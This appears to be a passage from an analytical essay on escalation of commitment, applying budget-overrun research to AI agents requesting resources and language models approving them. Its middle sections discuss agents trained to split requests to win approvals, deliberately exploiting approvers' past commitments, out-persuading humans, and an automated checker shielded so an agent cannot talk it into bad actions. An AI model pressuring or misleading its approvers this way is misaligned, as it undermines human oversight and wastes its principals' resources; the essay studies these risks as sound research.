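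GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the most expensive programmes and finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver on time and within budget. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapons. The average time to deliver a first capability has risen to over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further because some programmes have delayed intermediate steps without changing their final delivery dates. The hospital's team similarly spent 40 but lowered its stated remaining cost by only 5. An approver who checks only the promised date or only the next payment will miss these warning signs.

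The Congressional Research Service notes that programmes on a faster route, intended to take no more than five years, may not have to report cost breaches under Nunn-McCurdy. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 programmes that use this route. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 entered with immature technology, which is where a low estimate is most likely. But $49 billion is about 2% of the $2.4 trillion, so the exemption cannot account for most of the delay and overspending.

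GAO's findings don't prove that the rules have failed, since costs might have grown faster without them. The records of individual decisions are more informative, and they suggest that showing Congress the full price can reduce an order before work starts but seldom stops a weapon the Pentagon considers essential. The Pentagon won't have the full estimate for Sentinel until it decides on the new Milestone B, after more than two further years of work.

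## AI agents as requesters and people as approvers

Congress considers funding for a weapons programme about once a year, while a coding agent like Attocode's can ask its user for more tokens again after two minutes.

An AI agent's requests could lead people to escalate in three ways. The agent may honestly underestimate how much the work still needs. It may have learned in training to make requests that people approve, without intending to mislead them. Or it may deliberately use what the approver has already committed to get more. Researchers have measured underestimation directly. The evidence that training could teach such a habit is indirect, and the evidence on deliberate pressure comes from persuasion experiments that did not involve budgets.

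### Estimates that are honest but too low

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can forecast their own token use. Eight leading models from several companies each tried four times to repair each of 500 real faults in open-source software, taken from SWE-bench Verified. In separate runs, each model could explore the code and run existing tests before forecasting how many tokens a full repair would take.

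All eight models tended to underestimate how many tokens they would use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best, so even the best set of forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39 squared). Bai and colleagues chart the shortfall but don't give an average. The shortfall was largest for input tokens, the ones a model reads, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use ran into the millions.

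A possible reason is that at each round the model reads the whole conversation so far, including every file it has opened. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 275,000 tokens over ten rounds but 1,050,000 over twenty. An agent that expects ten rounds and needs twenty will therefore use nearly four times its forecast. Each equal increment also covers less work than the one before. The first 275,000 tokens cover ten rounds, and the next 275,000 cover only four. Suppliers charge much less for text the model has read before, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. But re-reading was still the largest expense at every stage of the work for the one model whose costs Bai and colleagues broke down.

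The forecasting instructions included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the forecasts towards that figure. Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example on the two models that could still follow the instructions, and the underestimates got worse.

Some of the error is unavoidable because the same model can take very different routes to the same repair. Token use varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem, but the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. This random variation would make some forecasts too high and others too low, so it cannot explain why all eight models erred in the same direction.

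An approver can't easily correct the forecasts by judging how hard the job looks. On 6.7% of the problems that human experts thought would take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

The request itself may be more informative. When a model worked on the same problem several times, its more expensive runs were no more successful than its moderately priced ones, and they involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, by under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A request for more tokens is therefore often evidence that the task is less likely to succeed, just as each failed attempt was evidence against the chemist's doubtful method.

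Agents are slow to recognise that a run is failing. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs to the models that had produced them and asked at each step whether the task could still succeed. On runs that eventually failed, the answer was still yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping at the first "no" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That trade is probably worthwhile for cheap, routine repairs, but a company might accept a lot of wasted computing to avoid losing one important result.

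Low estimates can cause a loss even when the approver is unbiased, as happened at the hospital. These experiments show that current agents make low estimates, but no person had to approve the spending, so the experiments cannot show how often such estimates lead to escalation.

### Too few tokens, too many minutes

Models can also overestimate what they need. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from writing a trivial program to summarising a document, and the larger models finished them in 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Models probably overestimate because they have no clock and learned about durations from text by people, who take minutes or hours to do the same work.

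The two smaller models in the study tended to underestimate instead, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. One of them slightly overestimated trivial tasks, but its estimates for very hard tasks were only 39% of the actual time. In a separate test with multi-step tasks, GPT-4o underestimated the duration of three of its four runs that lasted about ten minutes.

Perhaps models give mid-range estimates that are too high for small jobs and too low for large ones. That would fit the narrow range of the token forecasts, but nobody seems to have asked the same models to estimate both time and tokens for the same tasks. A task can also use many tokens but take little time, because a model reads 100,000 tokens far faster than a person can. An approver therefore can't assume that an agent that asks for too few tokens will also ask for too few hours on a rented machine.

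Estimates that are too high could make people stop too soon. In a blog commentary, Monperrus describes coding agents that estimate three or four weeks for work they then finish in eleven minutes. Such an agent may complete one phase, announce that the next will take a week or two, and ask whether to proceed. A user who believes the estimate may settle for a smaller repair and drop the most ambitious work. These examples are anecdotes, but they suggest that an AI unit could waste unusually little money on bad projects because people refuse its good ones too.

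### Uber's AI budget

Uber is the best-known case of a company overspending on coding agents. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to earlier reports. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) traces it to an April interview in which Uber's chief technology officer said the company had blown through its 2026 AI budget, and places the overspending in the first quarter. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) also reports that Uber exceeded its budget early in the year. The overspending is therefore well supported, but "four months" is approximate, and none of these reports gives the size of the budget.

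Low estimates by agents probably did not cause the overspending. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber had also encouraged use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their use of AI tools. Uber reports that from February to August, weekly users grew sevenfold and weekly requests to the models grew 9.4-fold. Most of that growth came after the overspending, but it shows how quickly a forecast of total use could go wrong even if every estimate for a single task were correct.

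Uber's response doesn't look like escalation either. It limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, and says its total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. The limit is a mental budget that software can enforce, though someone who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month.

In May, Uber's chief operating officer said it was very hard to connect the use of coding agents with useful new features for customers. Without an estimate of the benefit, Uber could control the cost but could not apply the standard rule to judge whether the spending was worthwhile.

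### Habits that training could reward

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for finishing a task that needs $100 of computing, and approvers grant 50% of requests for $100 but 60% of first requests for $50. Asking for the money in two halves will earn more rewards if approvers grant more than 83% of second requests, because 60% of 83% is about 50%.

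An agent trained with approvers who rarely refuse a second request would learn to split a request in two, even if it knew nothing about sunk costs and had no intention of hiding the total. If approvers always checked the total still needed, the agent would have no reason to split the request. Approvers like Garland's students, who were equally willing to grant large and small requests, would teach it to ask for everything at once. The habit would develop only if people's approvals rewarded it, but every copy of the trained agent could then have it.

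The closest evidence comes from an attempt to train agents to be more accurate. Lin and colleagues started with a small model that correctly judged whether a task was still feasible only 25.5% of the time. Training on examples with correct answers raised this to about 90%. They then added rewards for good estimates of the remaining cost, and the model's ranges then contained the true figure up to 47% of the time. Rewards can therefore change what an agent reports about its costs. It is reasonable to expect that rewards for getting approval would do so too, but the experiment did not test that.

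There is also little sign that agents already have the habit. The coding agent in Ramp Labs' study never used its tool for requesting more budget. That is one agent in one setting, and the next version could behave differently. A company that trains its own agents could lower the risk by rewarding accurate estimates as well as finished work, and by not rewarding approvals themselves.

### Deliberate use of earlier approvals

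A human requester can start with a low figure and count on the approver's reluctance to abandon half-finished work, as Robert Moses did with his roads. An AI agent could do the same if it had a reason to want more resources and expected the tactic to work.

An AI agent's success at getting its requests approved would depend partly on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and other experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

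The conversations were all in writing, which favours a system that can produce a lot of text quickly. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. An organisation could therefore restrict funding requests to a standard form with a few figures, although nobody has tested whether that would remove the advantage in budget decisions.

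The donors gave once to a charity, so unlike someone funding the same project for the fifth time, they had no earlier spending to justify and no results to review. The experiment therefore cannot show that AI is good at exploiting past commitments. A finance director also has more reason to check the claims than someone chatting with a stranger, and usually more time.

Mentioning past spending could work against the agent. People who keep a mental budget become more willing to stop as the total rises, so telling them "you have already invested $300,000" might lead them to end the project. The statement can also be honest and useful, because an approver needs to know how far the total has moved from the first estimate. The wording alone will rarely show whether an agent is informing the approver or pressuring them.

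Some developers already guard against pressure of this kind. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated checker that can approve individual actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker does not see the agent's own explanations, to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. This is a precaution, and Anthropic does not report that agents use this tactic to get larger budgets.

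### People who answer the same question all day

Claude Code also provides the most data on how people respond to an agent's repeated requests. In its standard manual mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to the same article. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. When the agent instead presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

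These requests are for permission to take an action, such as running a test or deleting a file. They don't include a remaining cost, and the user doesn't have to decide whether a project is still worth funding. The 97% approval rate is therefore not evidence for or against escalation. It is also weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if only 3 in 100 were for actions the user didn't want.

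The gap between prompts and plans is also hard to interpret. People may read a plan more carefully because it arrives once and covers a lot of work. But a plan also contains many choices that a user might want to change, and little effort is wasted if the user sends it back before the work begins. If closer reading explains part of the gap, that is a reason to ask for approval of a whole job with its full estimated cost rather than for many small payments.

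A separate experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it was measuring their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

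Tiredness or habit could explain that fall, but so could a difference between the groups, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, and the later group would have contained more careless people from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own.

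Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it announces in the post that automated checking will replace manual prompts as the default for several customer groups. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, which makes manual approval look poor by comparison. The detailed counts make the experiment more useful than a bare claim, but an independent study of people working on their own projects would be more convincing.

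As an illustration, if the same refusal rates applied to a bad project that needed five approvals, an approver with a 17% chance of refusing each request would stop the project 61% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 23%. Fatigue could therefore keep a bad project going even if the approver had no reluctance to write off past spending. The two causes should be distinguishable, because a tired approver would also approve a request for a new project more readily, whereas someone who is escalating would be more lenient only toward the project they had already funded.

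Many people find ways to avoid repeated approval prompts. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If budget approvers did the same, they would set up automatic top-ups, and spending would continue by default, as it did in the version of Brockner, Shaw and Rubin's entrapment experiment in which participants spent more.

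### How AI units differ from human teams

No experiment has compared AI and human requesters over a series of funding decisions, so the last column below is inferred from research on people.

| | Human project team | AI unit | Likely effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | A few a year | Possibly hundreds a day across a company | Stronger, if approvers stop reading them |
| Time between requests | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours | Unclear: the first estimate is fresh in memory, but there is little time to think |
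| Records | Spread over reports and invoices | Software can log the cost of every step | Weaker, if each request shows the totals |
| Career | Jobs and reputations may depend on the project | None of its own | Weaker, unless its owner or supplier influences the requests |
| Effect of stopping | The team may break up | Software can save the work and restart it later | Weaker |

The number of requests is the difference most likely to cause trouble. Uber's engineers run more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, according to Mills. If 1% of them led to a request for more money and each request took a minute to consider, approvals would take five hours a day. A company would have to approve small requests automatically, as it does with small expense claims, and review the total for each AI unit instead.

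Records have the opposite effect. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment for AI agents that do research, in which every paid service reports its cost. The agent can check its balance at any time, and work stops when the money runs out, even halfway through a training run. A display for the approver could use the same log. At the second request, it would have shown the hospital's approver that the total had risen by 44%, without the approver having to find the first request and compare the figures.

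The display should also include the remaining cost and the expected benefit, so that approvers don't stop a project worth finishing just because spending has reached their mental budget. The remaining cost is still a forecast, but a company with logs of thousands of finished agent tasks has far more history to learn from than a utility that builds two reactors in a generation. It can calculate how far the final cost usually exceeds the estimate and raise the next estimate by the same proportion. The correction will be right on average if the new tasks resemble the old ones, but it will often be wrong for a single task because the forecasts tracked actual use only weakly.

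A simpler check uses the average cost per step so far. If an agent has spent C_k after k steps and the whole task will take T steps, the estimated remaining cost is

(C_k / k) × T − C_k.

A simple formula assumes that each remaining step will use as much as the average step so far, so an agent that has spent $300 on three of ten steps would need another $700. Lin and colleagues tried this formula in a simulated warehouse with a fixed number of turns, and for money it often did as well as the models' own estimates. It underestimates when later steps use more than earlier ones. In the earlier example of a coding agent that re-reads its conversation, the formula predicts another 275,000 tokens after ten of twenty rounds, but the agent will use 775,000.

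Few organisations seem to use their records in this way yet. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) observes that budgets for AI work usually don't adapt as a project progresses, although advertising platforms have long managed their customers' budgets over time.

An agent also has no salary or future employer, so the reputational motive in Kanodia and colleagues' model does not apply to it directly. But a manager who championed an AI unit may want it to look successful, and the approver's own reputation is at stake whoever sends the request. A supplier that charges by the token also earns more when the unit uses more tokens, much as Georgia Power's profit grew with the delays at Vogtle.

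*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a reputation that earns it more freedom, and should receive a reserve budget only if it stays with its user for a minimum number of reviews. This might encourage reliable work. But if admitting that a task has failed lowers the agent's reputation, an agent that responds to the incentive has a reason to hide the failure, which is the problem Kanodia and colleagues described in human managers. To avoid this, the design would need to reward early warnings. The design also requires a person to approve each action that spends money, so an agent that spends often could tire its approver.

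Stopping an AI unit should be easier than stopping a human team, since nobody loses a job and the approver doesn't have to disappoint colleagues. But the unit may have built up useful knowledge of the task. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that ending an agent can discard this knowledge and recommends saving it. An approver who can pause a project with little loss and resume it later has less reason to continue while waiting for better information, a reason that was given for going on with Vogtle.

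### The experiment that would test it

No published study appears to have had AI agents ask people for successive increments of budget, computing power or staff. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests to designers that an agent near the end of its budget might negotiate for more, but it reports no experiment.

The test with the company's billing software could be adapted for this purpose. Participants would act as finance director and keep part of the value left at the end, so bad approvals would cost them real money. An AI agent would do the work and write either one request for the full sum or a series of requests for increments. The researchers would know the true remaining cost.

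The researchers could measure the effect of low estimates by showing some participants the true figures instead of the agent's and seeing how much less they spent on bad projects. They could also train two copies of the agent, rewarding one for finished tasks and the other for accurate estimates, to see whether the first learned to ask for less at the start. To measure the effect of deliberate pressure, they could instruct some agents to win approval by any honest means, then remove every mention of earlier approvals from half of the messages before participants read them.

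Two further comparisons would distinguish escalation from other explanations. Halfway through, newcomers with the same information would replace some participants, which would show whether having approved the earlier requests made a difference. Late in the session, everyone would receive a request for an unrelated new project with equally poor prospects. If people approved it as readily as requests for the old project, fatigue would be the better explanation.

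An experiment with eight groups would need more than 3,000 people, because detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 60% with a probability of 80% takes about 390 people in each group. Researchers could start with the low estimates, which agents are already known to produce, and show half of the participants the first estimate, the money spent and the corrected remaining cost. That part would need only two groups, and a company could run it with its own approvers.

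## Language models as approvers and advisers

A company that gets hundreds of funding requests a day from its AI units might let a language model answer them. A model doesn't get tired, so approval fatigue should not be a problem. But researchers have only begun to test whether models give weight to past spending, as people often do.

The most direct test so far is by Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. They gave versions of Staw's investment exercise to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in 6,500 trials across four studies.

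### One model deciding alone

In 2,000 of the trials, o4-mini played an executive with $20 million to split between two divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. In half of these trials o4-mini had chosen which division got the earlier money, and in the other half a predecessor had chosen. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to that division on average.

| Who chose the division | Its results since then | Average amount ($ million) |
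|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | Bad | 5.18 |
| The model | Good | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | Good | 14.19 |

The model mostly allocated money according to the divisions' results. It gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had chosen the division itself, whereas Staw's students gave the most to failing divisions they had chosen. The model never gave more than $8 million to a failing division it had chosen.

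The gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million may come entirely from a warning in one of the prompts, rather than from responsibility for the first choice. When the model had made that choice, the prompt also warned it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. The prompt about a predecessor had no such warning.

Barkett and colleagues also tested o4-mini as an adviser to a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When the division had failed and the vice-president wanted to put more money into it, the model supported this in none of 500 trials. The results for other plans are hard to interpret because the paper describes the same percentages both as support for the vice-president's plan and as support for escalation, which are the same only when the plan is to escalate. For example, when the vice-president wanted to leave a failing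 division, the figure was 12.6%, which could mean either that the model seldom supported this sensible plan or that it seldom supported staying in the division.

### Committees and characters

In another 500 trials, two models exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was the sole decision-maker and the other its assistant, and in 99.2% when they decided jointly as equals. If these figures are right, a company that lets AI agents confer before spending could get much worse decisions than from one agent alone.

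There are reasons to doubt them. The results table gives the average share of money for the consumer products division as 0.462 with a sole decision-maker and 0.992 with equals, which are just the escalation rates again. The two averages are also inconsistent with the overall average of 0.487 in the same table, since

(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 = 0.728.

This may be a copying error that does not affect the escalation rates. If consumer products was the failing division in about half of the trials, the overall share would be close to one half no matter how often the models escalated.

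A second discrepancy is more worrying. According to the paper, about 68 trials in each condition would have escalated if the arrangement made no difference. But the models escalated in 364 of the 500 trials, so the expected number is about 182 per condition, and 68 is the expected number without escalation. This may be a wording error, but if the labels in the data are reversed, the equals escalated in only 0.8% of trials and the finding reverses. Barkett and colleagues link to their data, so a recount could settle this.

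In the last 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The executive had stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and more than 60% in nearly every trial.

Barkett and colleagues had no version without these pressures, so they compared the average with an even split. But there is no reason to think o4-mini would have split the money evenly without them. The stock options would also have given the character a financial reason to fund the division even if nobody had spent anything on it before. Funding it for that reason is closer to the behavior of Kanodia and colleagues' self-interested manager than to a sunk cost effect.

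The 2,000 trials also provide less evidence than answers from 2,000 people would, because they all repeated one prompt. The quartiles in the paper imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61%, and about another quarter were exactly 83.6%.

The study can't show whether a sentence like "you are responsible for the success of the billing project" would matter in an approver's instructions. A company might well include such a sentence, though it is unlikely to give the approver a backstory that includes a divorce.

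### Questions the model may have read before

Barkett and colleagues kept the two divisions and the dates, 1967 and 1972, from Staw's exercise. o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of the exercise, along with the standard advice to ignore sunk costs. If so, its good decisions may reflect recall of that material rather than an ability to apply the advice to an unfamiliar budget.

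*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, would continue a project with poor prospects. The questions either came from textbooks or described invented projects, and the prompts either named the psychological effect under study or presented the question as routine work. The prompts also gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. In all twelve combinations, mentioning past spending changed how often the model chose to continue by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

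The same method did detect a model acting out a famous experiment. When the prompt named a classic study of conformity, gpt-oss-120B agreed with an obviously wrong majority in 83% of answers, but it never did so when the prompt left the name out. Because the method can detect such a pattern, the lack of one for sunk costs is informative. However, the sunk-cost questions stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, whereas a real approver gets the requester's estimate instead.

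Correct answers to a well-known question can also be misleading. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of text. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the original question correctly all 500 times, but got an edited version wrong all 500 times.

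Jev was more consistent on sunk costs. All 2,000 of its answers to Arkes and Blumer's plane question and an edited version of it were against investing. But past spending raised the probability it assigned to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original and from zero to about 9% in the edited version. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since the company that has already spent money in the plane question is also closer to finishing.

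A shift that small is harmless if it adds about 6 percentage points to every project's probability of approval, because it would then change only the closest decisions. But it might instead multiply the odds of approval. Going from 1% to 6.5% multiplies the odds by about 6.9, which would turn a 30% probability into 75%. Finding out which it is would require testing Jev on projects near break-even, where a company most needs a good approver.

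Imperatrice and colleagues note that other studies conflict. A 2025 study found that language models had little sensitivity to sunk costs, and a 2026 study found effects that varied in size and direction between models.

### Longer histories

The models in these studies made one or two decisions, whereas an approver considering a tenth increment has nine earlier approvals in its records. The closest tests with longer histories do not involve money.

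Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested recent models as search agents. Each agent had to answer a question from a small set of invented documents, using at most 12 searches or document openings. Its record already contained ten steps. For some agents these steps pursued a dead end, and for others they were neutral and equally long. Xiao and Yu measured how often the agent then switched to a productive line of search. They also told some agents that the same earlier work was their own and others that it was somebody else's.

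| Model | Fall in switching after a dead end (percentage points) | Extra switching if the work was someone else's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | -8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | -3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | -0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | -1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | -0.5 |

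After a neutral history, every model except Qwen3-Next switched in all of its trials. A dead end therefore kept Claude Opus 5 from finding the productive line about 15% of the time. The smallest decreases in the table could be due to chance.

It made no detectable difference whose work it was, which counts against self-justification as an explanation. The cause may be simpler than a sunk cost effect. For instance, a model may reuse words from its record in the next search. If approvers behave the same way, replacing one model with another that reads the same history would achieve little. Giving a fresh model only the remaining cost and the expected benefit might work better, but that model would not see how far earlier estimates had slipped.

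*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a many-round game in which players pick one kind of sea animal to fill a net with, then receive a series of offers. The designers of the original game used it to study why people stick with goals they should abandon. The paper concludes that models seldom choose goals as people do, which is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for human approvers in experiments. The finding is less relevant to funding, because the game has no requester and no estimate of the remaining cost.

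### The form of the request and the approver's instructions

An AI requester could influence a model approver through the layout of a request. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested how models respond to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information in a decision task designed for people. The models responded far more strongly than people did, and the nudges led to both better and worse results. Recent reasoning models came closer to the human level only some of the time, and they used a lot of computation when they did.

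A request form with "approve" already selected could make a model more likely to approve. People in Brockner, Shaw and Rubin's entrapment experiment spent more when continuing was the default, and a model might be swayed even more easily. An agent rewarded for approvals could learn which layouts get requests approved, even if nobody intended it to. A standard request form would help here too, provided that the company, not the agent, controls its layout.

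Telling the approver to be objective is a less dependable safeguard. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 30 types of judgement bias, one of which was the sunk cost effect. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same question without the biasing detail. Adding an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts lowered average accuracy by about 4 points.

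The effect varied widely between types of bias. The instruction helped when the bias came from describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, but it cut accuracy on mental accounting questions from 33.4% to 16.8%. Sunk cost was not among the five types that improved most or the five that worsened most, so the average effect is a poor guide to sunk cost. An instruction to ignore past spending would also be more specific than the one Huang and colleagues used.

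### People who ask a model for advice

A company can instead keep a person as approver and have a model advise them. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment on this by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that studies how people make decisions. The final sample was 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States.

Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and the local library then offered a better room for free. Half had paid a nonrefundable $300 fee. The others had paid a $30 deposit and owed another $270 on the day. The library was the better choice for everyone.

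Without a model, people who had paid the full fee were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid the deposit. The gap was 16 points among people who had to message Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. The model's answer was that the library was better, regardless of how much they had spent. The gap did not fall significantly when using the model was optional, or when its replies were questions meant to prompt reflection rather than an answer.

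However, the two versions of the question differ in remaining cost as well as past spending. Moving to the library saves $270 for someone who has paid only the deposit, and nothing for someone who has paid in full. That saving may explain some of the 29-point gap. Advice to choose the library would narrow the gap whatever its cause, so the experiment shows that a model can improve this decision, but not that it removes a sunk cost effect.

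People who had to use a model were also more likely to drop out (70% finished, compared with 94% of those without one), and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT warns that its results could shrink considerably or reverse under worst-case assumptions.

The advice had no detectable effect on a later question about a cinema ticket, which everyone answered without the model. An approver would therefore probably need advice on every request, which takes time. The median session lasted almost ten minutes for people who had to use the model and six for people who had none. The same model also gave bad advice on a question about magazine subscriptions, making people more likely to be swayed by a decoy, an inferior offer that makes another one look attractive.

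### AI units that approve one another's requests

Even a model approver with no bias towards past spending would have granted all five requests for the hospital's records system if it had accepted the team's low estimates. AI agents also tend to underestimate their token use, so a company should worry about low estimates at least as much as about sunk costs. A model approver needs the same running total and corrected estimate as a human one.

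Using the same model as requester and approver could make the problem worse, because the approver may make the same errors and accept a low estimate. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by getting the approver's own estimate before showing it the requester's.

Repeated reviews by language models may also give less protection than repeated reviews by people. A 17% chance of refusal at each of five reviews gives a 61% chance of at least one refusal only if the reviews are independent. Five copies of one model may all react the same way to a request, and then the chance of stopping the project stays close to 17%.

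None of these studies had a model approve three or more payments to the same project, or compared one large request with several small ones. None had an AI agent ask an AI approver for resources to spend. The results on pairs of models come closest, but they need to be recounted before anyone relies on them.

Researchers could run a first test without human participants by giving a model the hospital's five requests one at a time, with an invented project in place of the records system. In some runs the model would keep its earlier approvals in the conversation, while in others it would start afresh at each request, with the same figures for past and future spending. To get the first approvals, the researchers would have to use the team's low estimates and reveal the true remaining costs later, ideally at the third request, when even a weak bias towards past spending would be enough to make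 the model continue.
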